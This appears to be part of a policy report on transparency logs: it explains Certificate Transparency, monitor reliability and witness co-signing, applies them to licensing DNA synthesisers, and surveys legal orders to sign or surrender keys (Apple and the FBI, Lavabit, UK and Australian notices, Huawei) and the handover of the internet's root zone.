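DigiNotar could not tell which certificates its own servers had signed, and most owners of stolen software keys apparently don't notice the theft. Outsiders know even less about what has been signed, because they see only the signatures that reach them. A transparency log is a public, append-only record of everything an authority has signed, designed so that anyone can detect later changes. Website certificates have had such logs since 2013, long enough for researchers to measure how well the logs run and whether anyone reads them.

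### A tree of hashes

A log with eight entries, A to H, is enough to show how the record works.

1. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs (AB, CD, EF and GH), then in fours (ABCD and EFGH), and finally hashes those two together. The last result is the root hash, and the whole structure is a Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Changing any entry would change the root hash.
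2. The operator signs a summary containing the root hash, the number of entries and the time.
3. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes of D, AB and EFGH. A checker hashes C, combines it with D to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH. If the result equals the signed root hash, C is in the log.
4. To prove that the log has only grown, the operator connects an old summary to a new one. Suppose a checker kept the summary from when the log held only A to D, so that the root hash was ABCD. The operator supplies EFGH, and the checker combines the two and compares the result with the new root hash. If the operator had altered B in the meantime, it would have no practical way to find a hash that made the old summary fit the new one.

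Laurie (2012), in *Certificate Transparency*, an early draft of the standard for web logs, defines both proofs for logs of any size.

Each time the log doubles in size, a proof of inclusion needs one more hash. A proof for a log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes, which is slightly longer than the 852-byte proof that Cai and colleagues attached to a Linux program. The checker doesn't need the other entries, so a small device with no network connection can do the calculation if the proof comes with the file.

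### Certificate Transparency

Google engineers designed the web's system of public logs after the attack on DigiNotar. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013) describes it as an experimental internet standard. Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority sends its contents to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically up to 24 hours. The certificate authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate, and browsers reject certificates that have too few.

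Chrome began to require public logging for all new certificates in April 2018, Apple's products followed that October, and Firefox did so in 2025. All five browsers examined in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* enforce this requirement. Chrome, Firefox and Safari each require two timestamps, or three for certificates that last more than 180 days, and each trusts seven or eight log operators. A dishonest certificate authority therefore needs two dishonest operators to help it hide a certificate. But the certificate authority chooses which of the approved logs to use, as Kong, James and colleagues point out in *CTng* (2026).

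Auditors check that the logs are run correctly, and monitors read the entries to look for suspicious certificates. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) notes that auditors can produce irrefutable cryptographic evidence, for example that an operator deleted an entry. Monitors can't do the same for a wrongly issued certificate, because only the website's owner knows whether they asked for it.

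Public logs can also fail. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) listed 88 public logs as of October 2018, of which only 40 were running normally, 13 had errors, and 19 had shut down. Chrome's built-in list had 32 logs, six of them already disqualified. In 2021 a single bit changed in one of DigiCert's logs, probably because of a hardware fault, and the root hash no longer matched the entries. A correction would have looked like tampering, so DigiCert had to stop using the log for new certificates. Websites were barely affected because their certificates were in other logs as well. A fleet of machines that trusted only that log could not have accepted anything new.

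The volume of certificates has also forced a redesign. Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters* explains that the original logs answered each request from a database, and that some now hold billions of entries for certificates expiring in a single period. Newer logs publish the tree as fixed files called tiles, which ordinary web storage can copy and deliver cheaply. A draft at the IETF, which writes internet standards, proposes Merkle tree certificates, which build logging into the certificate itself. The designers want to save space because each timestamp needs a signature, and quantum-resistant signatures are much longer than current ones.

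### Whether monitors find everything

Few website owners can read the logs themselves. Li and colleagues calculated that even the smallest sufficient set of logs grew by 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. SSLMate, an American company that monitors the logs, has a 51-terabyte database of their contents, according to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*. Most owners therefore rely on companies like SSLMate to search the logs for them.

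In October 2018, Li and colleagues asked five monitors for all the unexpired certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites, pooled the results, and counted how many of the pooled certificates each monitor had missed. The best missed 12.6% of 382,051 certificates and the worst, Google's, missed 52.3%. The true figures could be higher, since a certificate that all five missed would not be in the pool. The monitors did much better on less popular sites, and all five found the certificates of the 50 sites that had only one.

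These figures alarmed people but are disputed. Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked on a public mailing list what could be done about the problem. Andrew Ayer, SSLMate's founder, replied that the researchers had misused his service, reading only the first page of multi-page results and counting certificates that no browser would accept. He said they had been unable to show him a single valid certificate that his monitor had missed. Ayer has a commercial interest, and his reply covers only his own monitor, but his objection about unread pages is specific and would explain a large gap.

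Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, partly settle the dispute. They queried six monitors daily for 52 days in early 2020 about some 4,000 websites, and collected 964,050 certificates. Each monitor missed between 8.4% and 65.7% of these at some point, but many of the gaps were temporary. SSLMate and crt.sh, a free monitor now run by Sectigo, eventually returned every certificate, with delays of up to two days at SSLMate. Delays at Censys, another monitor, lasted up to 15 days. Facebook's monitor never returned 384,560 of the certificates, largely because it lost results when it split them across pages. The data are old, and Facebook has since fixed that fault.

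An attacker could exploit such faults. Entrust's monitor treated capital and small letters as different, so someone could have hidden a false certificate from it by writing the site's name as "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm". Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) show in *Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates* that malformed international characters can mislead monitors in the same way. They found 249,300 certificates that broke the rules for such characters, but no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

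Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, proposed an extension to the logs that would let website owners verify that a monitor's notifications were correct. They would need to trust the monitor less, but they would still have to act on the notifications.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission. Fina said it had typed in the address by mistake during internal tests. All twelve were in public logs, but nobody drew attention to them until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

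Cloudflare operates both logs and a monitor, but it still missed the unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (Cloudflare, 2025) gives three reasons. The company's system did not send alerts for certificates that named an IP address. Cloudflare issues so many certificates of its own that its staff couldn't review the alerts by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

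A post on Hacker News raised the matter on 1 September. Someone then reported it to Cloudflare twice through its programme for security flaws, and Cloudflare misjudged both reports. It began to investigate on 3 September, after a message to a public mailing list. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening. Fina had already revoked nine of the twelve, five of them within about half an hour of issue, and it revoked the remaining three the next morning.

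*Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed the three certificates that were still valid. Within two days, other readers had found a certificate for an address belonging to Oracle, several for private network addresses and some with spaces in the site names, all of which had also been public.

There is no evidence that anyone misused the certificates Fina issued for 1.1.1.1, though Cloudflare can't rule it out. Windows trusted Fina by default, while Chrome, Firefox, Apple's products and Android did not. Most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have issued these without logging them, and Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one".

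### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can keep two trees, showing a victim's computer one that contains a false certificate and the monitors one without it. Each tree only grows, so each side's checks succeed. The remedy in Laurie's standard is for people to compare the signed summaries they receive, since two different root hashes for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated. Researchers have proposed ways, known as gossip, for browsers and monitors to exchange summaries automatically, but according to Kong and colleagues, nobody has deployed them on the web.

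An operator could also return a timestamp and then never add the certificate. Comparing summaries doesn't reveal this, because everyone sees the same incomplete tree. Someone has to take the timestamp from a certificate in use and request proof of inclusion from the log. Browsers don't do this, partly because each request would tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. Google checks a random sample of certificates from Chrome users who have agreed to it. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* tests these arrangements in a formal model. With logs as the standard describes them, the guilty party can be identified only if the log's operator is honest. Google's kind of audit removes that condition, but comparing summaries does not.

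Another defence is to have independent witnesses co-sign each summary. A witness remembers the last summary it signed, asks the operator to prove that the new tree has only grown from it, and signs only if the proof is correct. A device then rejects summaries that too few witnesses have signed. If it requires *k* of *n* witnesses, an operator with two versions of the log needs *k* signatures on each, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. Under a 3-of-5 rule, one dishonest witness is enough for both versions to be accepted. A 4-of-5 rule raises that to three, but two offline witnesses can then block every new entry. A 5-of-7 rule tolerates either two dishonest witnesses or two offline ones.

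Kong and colleagues propose a similar job for monitors. A quorum of them would check all the logs and jointly sign the result, and a browser would need to contact only one. Their prototype could handle the web's present volume of certificates with 32 monitors, up to eight of which could be dishonest. The design has not been used publicly, and it assumes that someone can recruit enough independent monitors.

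### Logs for software and firmware

The same trees can record programs. When a developer downloads a package written in the programming language Go, the standard tool compares the package's fingerprint with the one in Go's checksum database, a log that Google operates, and won't install the package if they differ. Developers can turn this check off for private code. If a thief takes over an author's account and publishes a malicious version, the log records it like any other version, and the author finds out only by watching the log. Go normally chooses the oldest version that meets a program's requirements, so a new version reaches most users slowly, which gives authors some time to respond.

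An imitation is harder to notice. In February 2025 the security company Socket reported a malicious copy of BoltDB, a popular Go package, published under a very similar name. Google's servers had been offering it since 2021. An author who watched the log for the real package's name would have received no alert.

Sigstore, an open-source project, offers a public log in which any developer can record a signature. Each project decides whether the software that checks its downloads requires a log entry. Google also logs the fingerprints of the system software for its Pixel phones. An owner can follow instructions on a computer to confirm that the phone's software is in the log, but a missing entry doesn't stop the phone from starting.

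Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, comes closer to what a proof-checking device would need. It handles AI requests that are too large for the phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it, and the servers prove what they are running with a statement signed by their hardware. Outside researchers can download and inspect the software. But Apple makes the phone, the servers and the log, so it could change all three, and researchers might notice but couldn't stop it.

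Published measurements of these software logs seem to be much scarcer than those of Certificate Transparency. They show what is technically possible but provide little information about how many people read the entries.

### What a log for the synthesisers would contain

A log for the 600 synthesisers would be small. If each machine received a licence every day, the log would gain 219,000 entries a year, and a proof of inclusion would need 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. At a kilobyte per entry, a year's log would take up about 220 megabytes, so a hospital could keep a full copy on a laptop. For AI chips, Petrie's off-switch scheme could need two billion signatures a day, more than a hundred times the 15 million entries that web logs received daily in 2022. The authority would therefore have to log one root hash for each large batch of licences and send each chip a proof that its licence was in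 the batch.

| Entry | What the public can read | What the machine does if it is not in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | The text, or a fingerprint and a count for secret entries | Refuses the list |
| Proof checker | The source code and the program's fingerprint | Refuses the update |
| Change of signers or threshold | The names and the new threshold | Refuses the change |
| Approval to print a listed hazard | A sealed fingerprint | Refuses the approval |
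| Order to disable a machine | The machine's number and the date | Obeys for 48 hours, then restarts |
| Licence | A fingerprint of the day's batch | Accepts the licence and shows a warning |

A browser has to accept a promise of logging because it must open a page immediately. A synthesiser can wait a few minutes for a full proof of inclusion under a summary that the witnesses have signed. It can also store the last summary it saw and require proof that the log has only grown since then. The file carries the proof, so this works for machines without an internet connection. A thief who copied the approvals key could not use it in secret, because the machine would reject any approval that was not in the log.

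Refusing everything that is not properly logged can harm websites for somebody else's error, as has happened on the web. Ayer reports in *GoDaddy Issues Thousands of Certificates That Don't Work in Safari (again)* that certificates issued by GoDaddy, an American company, during most of 30 May 2025 could fail in Safari because of a logging mistake. Other sites had trouble because their certificates relied on new DigiCert logs that Chrome accepted but Apple had not yet added to its list. The synthesiser authority should therefore wait until every machine recognises a new log before using it, and should publish in at least two logs with different operators.

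The last two rows of the table are more lenient for this reason. If unlogged licences didn't work, a broken log would eventually stop every hospital's machines. An order to disable a stolen machine has to work within minutes, even if the log is down. But if machines obeyed unlogged orders indefinitely, a government could shut down a rival's machines without leaving a public record. Restarting after 48 hours limits such a shutdown. It doesn't help a thief much, because a thief who cuts off a machine's connection to keep the log entry from arriving could have blocked the order the same way.

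### Logging approvals without naming laboratories

A public list of which laboratories may print which viruses would be useful to thieves and scientific rivals, so the log could contain only a fingerprint (a hash) of each approval. An outsider could still calculate the fingerprint of every possible approval and look for a match. With 600 machines and 200 listed hazards, there are only 120,000 combinations, which a laptop could try in under a second. The authority should therefore add a long random number to each approval before hashing it, and give the number to the laboratory and to an auditor in each of the three countries. The laboratory and auditors can then confirm that the entry matches the approval, while everyone else sees only that an approval exists.

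The number of entries is still useful. Suppose the log shows 412 approvals for March, and the authority can produce documents and random numbers for only 409. Then either someone has used the key three times without the authority's knowledge, or the authority is hiding something. DigiNotar's investigators had no reliable log for such a comparison.

Hiding information also makes log entries easier to miss. Sun and colleagues studied more than 42,000 certificates in which part of the website's name was hidden for privacy. Facebook's and Google's monitors couldn't find a certificate if all the names on it were partly hidden. The auditors would need to test that their software can find sealed approvals, including ones with unusual formatting.

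### Making someone read it, and acting on what they find

Cloudflare had a monitor and a strong reason to watch its own address, but it still missed twelve certificates. The synthesiser authority's rules should therefore name the organisations that must read the log and require that they be tested. Once a month, an auditor could add a harmless false entry, such as an approval for a machine that doesn't exist, and measure how long each organisation takes to report it. Li and colleagues similarly obtained 102 new certificates and searched for them. Facebook's monitor took more than four weeks to return them all.

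A log only detects bad signatures after the fact, which may be too late if the DNA has already been made. The authority can stop some of them from taking effect by adding a delay. A machine might apply additions to its hazard list immediately, but apply a list that removes a hazard only after seeing a witnessed summary dated at least 14 days after that list's log entry. The delay has to be longer than the slowest reader's time in the monthly tests, or nobody will object before the list takes effect. A delay would be harder to justify for approvals, because a vaccine laboratory may need an approval on the day of an outbreak.

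Punishment also has to come from outside the log. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* treats it as separate from the logging system, which only identifies who is responsible. On the web, browser makers punish companies, but only those on their own lists. When Zhang reported the Fina certificates to Mozilla's mailing list, a Mozilla employee could only ask Fina for a report, because Firefox had never trusted Fina. The hospitals in country C would be in a similar position if they found a suspicious entry from A's key holder, unless their own government could suspend that holder's key. They also couldn't tell from the entry why the key holder had signed, because a signature made under a secret court order looks the same as any other.

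## What the legal record shows about orders to sign or refuse

Court files and official notices sometimes show why a key holder signed something, which a log entry can't. Governments have ordered key holders to sign something, hand over the key, or refuse to sign or supply. Country A could, for example, order the synthesiser company to sign an update that makes one laboratory's machine report every sequence, hand over a copy of the approvals key, or refuse licences to hospitals in C.

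### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had an iPhone one of them had used, but not its passcode. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses, and it would load only system software that Apple had signed. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to write software that disabled the passcode protection. Without the erasing and the enforced delays between guesses, a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about a quarter of an hour. Weintraub's *Apple Argues It Should Not Be Compelled to Write Software* (2016), a law firm's account, says Pym issued the order before hearing from Apple.

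The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court had used the Act to make the New York Telephone Company help investigators record the numbers that suspects dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy a burden the order placed on it and whether investigators needed its help. The US government (2016) argued that the iPhone order passed the same tests. It said that Apple was closely connected to the case, that writing code was not in itself an undue burden, and that a court could act even though Congress had not.

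Apple (2016) replied that the Act only fills gaps in court procedure and cannot supply a power that Congress has declined to grant. Congress had decided in a 1994 law how far communications companies must help with wiretaps, and Apple accused prosecutors of trying to get around that law. Apple also cited the FBI director's testimony that the courts could not resolve the conflict between public safety and privacy. ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order* reports that Apple had warned in its earlier motion that other prosecutors would ask for similar orders within days.

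Apple's other main argument was about free speech. American courts have treated computer code as speech, and the government can't normally force people to say things they don't believe. Apple would have had to write the code and sign it, and iPhones treat Apple's signature as proof that Apple vouches for the code. *We asked a First Amendment lawyer if Apple's 'code is speech' argument* (Tsukayama, 2016) quotes the motion's claim that this "amounts to compelled speech and viewpoint discrimination". The argument's weakness is that nobody would have read the code for its message. It might work better for a hazard list, which is a public statement of what the authority considers dangerous, than for a licence that a server signs automatically.

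A footnote in the government's brief shows how easily an order to sign can become an order to hand over the key. The FBI could not alter the phone's software without Apple's source code and signing key. Prosecutors wrote that they had not demanded these because they thought Apple would object to that even more, but that Apple could hand them over instead if it preferred.

No court settled the question. The day before the hearing, the government announced that an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later the government had the data, and the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) cancelled the original order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused to issue a similar order that February, but his decision did not bind other courts, and the government abandoned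 its challenge to it after someone supplied the passcode.

### Lavabit

Lavabit was an American email service with about 400,000 customers, run by its founder, Ladar Levison. In the summer of 2013 investigators wanted to monitor one customer, who later turned out to be Edward Snowden. When Levison resisted an order to help, they obtained a warrant for everything needed to decrypt that customer's messages, which the legal site Just Security quotes as "including encryption keys and SSL keys". Lavabit's SSL keys protected every customer's connection to the service.

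Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit* reports that on 1 August the court ordered Levison to hand over the keys by the next day. He supplied them on paper, in type so small that investigators could hardly use them. On 5 August the court imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, and on 7 August he delivered the keys on a disk and closed the service. According to the ACLU of Virginia's *Challenge to Court Order for Encryption Key*, he believed he could no longer call the service secure once someone else had its keys.

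In April 2014 a federal appeal court upheld the penalty because Levison had not properly raised his arguments in the lower court. EFF, a digital rights group that supported him, points out that the judges did not decide whether the government can compel an email provider to give up its private key. So the main American cases on signing and on handing over keys both ended without a decision on whether the government can compel either.

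Levison had offered to collect the one customer's data himself, and the government had declined. An order to sign can be limited to one device, but a copied key works for everything it protects. If a court in A took the synthesisers' approvals key to investigate one laboratory, whoever held the copy could approve any order from any laboratory. Once the court papers became public, GoDaddy, Lavabit's certificate authority, revoked Lavabit's certificate because an outsider had the key. The synthesiser authority could adopt the same rule and replace any key it had disclosed, whatever the reason for the disclosure, but a court that had ordered secrecy might treat the replacement as contempt.

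### Capability notices in Australia and the UK

Australia and the UK have laws specifically for these demands. Under Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018, agencies can ask a company for voluntary help or order it to use an ability it already has. The Attorney-General can also issue a technical capability notice, which requires the company to build a new ability. Revealing a notice without permission can lead to five years in prison.

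No notice may require a company to create a "systemic weakness", which the Act defines as one that affects "a whole class of technology". A weakness introduced only into devices connected with a particular person does not count as systemic unless it is likely to endanger other people's information. The San Bernardino software might have passed this test, since the order covered one phone. Apple would presumably have argued that anyone who obtained the software could adapt it to other phones. A company that disputes a capability notice can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge.

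The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a similar notice once a judicial commissioner approves it. She gave one to Apple in January 2025, and the *Washington Post* revealed it the following month. The notice reportedly required access to data under Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud files so that even Apple can't read them. Apple stopped offering the setting in the UK. Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings* reports Apple's statement that it had never built a back door and never would.

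Apple also went to court. The Home Office, the Home Secretary's department, wanted the March 2025 hearing kept off the public list. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2025), which hears complaints about surveillance, refused and named the parties. It still let the government decline to confirm or deny that the notice existed, and planned to hear the case on "assumed facts", according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action* (2025). Lawyers would have argued about whether such a notice was lawful without anyone admitting that one existed.

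In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that the UK had dropped its demand. The *Financial Times* reported that the government issued a new order the next month. According to Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*, the new order covers only users in Britain. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case that autumn without deciding whether the notice was lawful, and Apple started a second in July 2026. The UK's information regulator ruled that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it held information about a notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

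On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) confirmed publicly that Apple had received a notice. It issued three judgments, of which one is public, one is open to Apple but not to the campaign groups, and one is closed to both. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for those excluded from the secret hearings. The notice's contents are still secret. The case should come to a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, reports that the judges can decide two of Apple's five grounds entirely in public, namely whether the power can reach interception outside the UK and whether ministers can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. If ministers can use it that way, they could perhaps order a certification authority to remove safeguards from its own signing equipment.

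The government lost its secrecy argument mainly because of its own conduct. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains that in 2025 the tribunal had felt bound to accept the Home Secretary's view of national security unless it was irrational or otherwise unlawful. In 2026 the judges inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief newspapers. The government had also let Apple brief senior members of the US administration. Without these briefings, the notice might well still be secret. Apple users in the UK still can't turn on the setting because, as TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order* notes, the ruling doesn't withdraw the notice.

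### Huawei and Android

Orders to refuse can be public. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, a published list of organisations with which trade is restricted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites "reasonable cause to believe" that Huawei had acted against American national security or foreign policy interests. The listing also covered 68 affiliates outside the United States. From 16 May, anyone sending Huawei or these affiliates goods, software or technology subject to American export rules needed a licence, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others* (2019).

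Huawei's phones ran Android, which has an open-source core that anyone may use. But Google decides which phones to certify, and only certified phones come with its app store, maps and email. A temporary licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) allowed some dealings to continue, and phones already on the market kept Google's services. New models launched without them, starting with the Mate 30 that September. Huawei built its own app store and later its own operating system, which sold well in China but did not restore its position in Europe.

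Nobody's phone stopped working. An authority over the synthesisers could similarly renew licences for C's existing machines but certify no new ones. This would hurt C's hospitals slowly and might provoke less protest than a shutdown. Companies have few ways to contest this kind of order. Apple could argue its case before judges in California and London, but the American export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review.

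Chinese law is broader on paper. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep its secrets, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and security services. Huawei says that these laws could not force it to install back doors and that no one has asked it to. China has no public equivalent of the London tribunal where a company could get a ruling on whether they could.

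### How well the defences work

Designers have proposed several ways to protect a key holder from such orders. Apple has published counts of government demands since 2013, but none of the other defences was in place in the cases above. Most of the table is therefore a judgement based on the designs and the law.

| Defence | Order to sign | Order to hand over a key | Order to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
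| Key holders in different countries | Stops it unless one country can reach enough holders | Stops it on the same condition | Can make it more powerful |
| Hardware that signs only logged items | Makes it visible | Stops copying of the key | No help |
| Devices that accept only public updates | Makes it visible | Stops secret use of the key | No help |
| Published counts of orders | Reveals it later | Reveals it later | Reveals it later, if users haven't noticed |

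Suppose two of the synthesisers' five key holders are in country A, two in B and one in C. If three must sign, no single country's courts can force a signature or collect enough keys to make one. A judge might fine the company until the foreign holders cooperated, as the Lavabit judge fined Levison. American courts generally don't punish people for failing to do the impossible, but they may be less forgiving towards a company that deliberately made itself unable to comply.

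Requiring more signatures gives more governments a veto. If the company held the only key, only A could order it to refuse. If four of the five must sign, A or B can block everything by ordering its two holders to refuse, and if all five must sign, C can too. But if any one holder can renew licences, an order to refuse can stop new rules but can't switch off the hospitals.

Holders in different countries can still be subject to the same country's orders. American export rules still apply to American technology when a foreign company re-exports it, so A could perhaps forbid a holder in B to supply C if the signing equipment or the synthesiser's software came from A. A holder with a large business in A would also be vulnerable to pressure from A. B could forbid its holders to obey foreign orders. The EU has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions since 1996, but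 many have left the sanctioned country rather than risk American penalties.

Hardware that signs only logged items would have protected a key like Levison's from copying, because the key never leaves the device and he couldn't have printed it. The court could still have demanded the device itself. It could also have ordered the device's maker to sign new firmware that skips the log, an order like the one in the San Bernardino case. The log also would not protect against an order to refuse, because a refusal produces no signature to record. Outsiders would see only that no licence had appeared.

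If each synthesiser checks the log itself, a court that holds the key can't use it secretly. But publicity doesn't always stop an order. The San Bernardino order was public from the start, so a log entry for the FBI's software would have revealed nothing new. Publicity also can't protect a key that reveals private information, because the key can be used without any device having to accept it. Although SecureDNA's scrambling keys don't decrypt anything, someone with a complete key could scramble likely sequences and look for matches among stored orders. If trusted parties kept old keys, a court could order them to hand the keys over, and no synthesiser could block their use.

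A stronger version would have every machine accept only files addressed to the whole fleet. Weakening one laboratory's machine would then require weakening all 600. That looks like a systemic weakness under Australia's definition, so a notice requiring it could be unlawful there as well as conspicuous. However, the authority could no longer send a repair to one faulty machine. Each log operator or witness whose signature the machines require is also another person a government can order not to sign.

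Published counts don't prevent any of the three demands. Australian law lets a company publish how many notices it received over a period of at least six months. American companies may report national-security demands only in broad ranges such as 0 to 499, so a company that received none could publish the same range as one that received 300. The synthesiser authority would probably receive very few orders, so the target could learn a lot from an exact count that rose from zero to one, and governments would therefore resist publishing exact counts.

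### Orders that leave no public record

The public knows about these cases because somebody resisted or talked. Levison closed his company and fought to unseal the file, Apple had the means to argue with two governments, and British officials spoke to newspapers. A key holder who complies with a secret order to sign does not appear in any collection of cases. Resistance is therefore overrepresented in the record, which also can't show how often governments issue such orders. The record is probably more complete for orders to refuse, since customers notice when a supplier leaves.

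Many demands may never become orders, and a company that agrees to a voluntary request has no order to challenge in court. The Australian government's annual reports for the Act's first years list voluntary requests by police and similar agencies but no capability notices. The reports don't cover the domestic intelligence service.

A government can also own the key holder. In 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. For decades the company sold machines whose encryption the two agencies could break to more than 100 governments. There was no court order that could later be unsealed. B and C would need to know who owns a key holder before they accept it on the basis of its neutral location.

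They could also agree with A that each government will, within, say, 90 days, tell auditors in the other two countries about any order it gives a key holder. This would be awkward for an honest government in some investigations, and the auditors would have no way to tell whether a government that reported nothing had given no orders or was hiding them.

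## How control of the internet's root passed out of US government hands

If B and C don't trust A to report its orders honestly, they may ask A to give up its special position. The United States gave up a similar position in 2016, when it ended its contract for managing the root of the internet's domain name system. No law or treaty required it to do so. The institutions that took over now have a ten-year record.

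### The root zone and the American contract

The domain name system translates names such as www.example.nl into numerical addresses. A server called a resolver does this for the user. It queries a root server to find the servers for .nl, queries one of those to find the servers for example.nl, and queries one of those for the address. All the root servers copy one short file, the root zone, which lists more than 1,400 top-level domains, such as .nl and .com, and the addresses of their servers. If someone deleted .nl from the file, Dutch websites and email would stop working as resolvers' stored copies of its entry expired.

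The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) has three functions, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2014): maintaining the root zone file, allocating blocks of numerical addresses, and assigning protocol parameters, the code numbers that let programs from different makers understand one another. For years Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, did most of this work under US research contracts. In January 1998 he asked the operators of eight of the other twelve root servers to copy the file from his computer instead of the official one, and they did. A White House adviser told him to reverse the change. He did so and said it had been a test.

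Later that year a non-profit company, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), took over the work under a contract with the US Commerce Department. When a country wanted to change its entry, ICANN checked the request, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) confirmed that ICANN had followed the procedure. Verisign, the American company that runs .com, then edited the file.

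Other governments objected that Washington could in principle delete a hostile country's domain. There is no public record of NTIA refusing a change that ICANN had approved, and Best Bits, a coalition of civil society groups, conceded that the American role had not been particularly "hands-on". But in 2005 the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography, after American religious groups complained. ICANN rejected it in 2007 and approved it in 2011. At UN summits in 2003 and 2005, China, Brazil and others argued for an international body. Snowden's leaks strengthened their case, and in October 2013 the heads of ICANN and the main technical organisations called for faster globalisation of the IANA functions.

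### The handover

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to hand over its role. It asked ICANN to organise a proposal that had broad support, kept the system secure and open, and met the needs of IANA's customers. It would not accept a replacement led by a government or an intergovernmental organisation. It added that the US government had meant its role to be temporary since 1998.

CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014) reports that even the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that some governments wanted in charge, welcomed the announcement. It also quotes Milton Mueller, a professor at Syracuse University, who warned that ICANN wanted autonomy like any organisation and that the internet community would need "countervailing forces" to keep it in check. NTIA had been such a force because it could give the contract to another organisation.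 In 2012 it had cancelled a competition for the contract, saying that no bidder, including ICANN, met its requirements. ICANN won the contract a few months later with a better bid.

Three groups wrote proposals, one for each IANA function, and a fourth worked out how to hold ICANN to account once nobody could take the contract away. The contract was due to end in September 2015, but the work took much longer than NTIA had planned, so NTIA extended it by a year. ICANN delivered the combined proposal in March 2016, and NTIA accepted it in June.

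Congress was divided. ICANN's (2014) collection of endorsements included a statement by a member who insisted that the contract should go to a government "under no circumstances". Budget laws barred NTIA from spending money to give up its role before the end of September 2016. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the handover would help Russia, China and Iran to censor the internet. His supporters could point to the formal vote governments would get in the new system, though it was only one of five. Congress did not renew the spending ban that September.

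Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas then asked a federal court in Texas to stop the handover. They argued that the government was giving away public property without Congress's consent, and that ICANN might interfere with .gov, which their websites used. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, had concluded earlier in September that the root zone was probably not government property. On 30 September the judge refused to intervene, and the contract ended that night.

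### What replaced the contract

ICANN set up a separate non-profit affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), to do the IANA work. PTI isn't independent, because ICANN is its only member, but it could be separated from ICANN without being rebuilt. Every month, the Customer Standing Committee, made up mainly of people from organisations that run top-level domains, checks PTI's performance against agreed targets, such as how quickly it processes a change.

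A review team examines PTI's work on names at least every five years and can start a process that could move the work to another operator. The first review, which ended in 2021, did not recommend this. The regional registries that receive address blocks and the engineers who set protocol standards have their own agreements with ICANN and can end them.

The "empowered community" replaced NTIA as ICANN's overseer. Its five members represent the country-code domains, the generic domains such as .com, the users of address blocks, ordinary internet users, and governments. The website of GAC, the governments' committee, lists its nine powers, which include rejecting budgets and bylaw changes, approving changes to the most important bylaws, and removing one director or the entire board. According to BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member*, it formally appoints every director except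 the president. ICANN's *Empowered Community Approval Action Community Forum* (2026) describes it as a way for these groups to organise under Californian law to enforce their powers.

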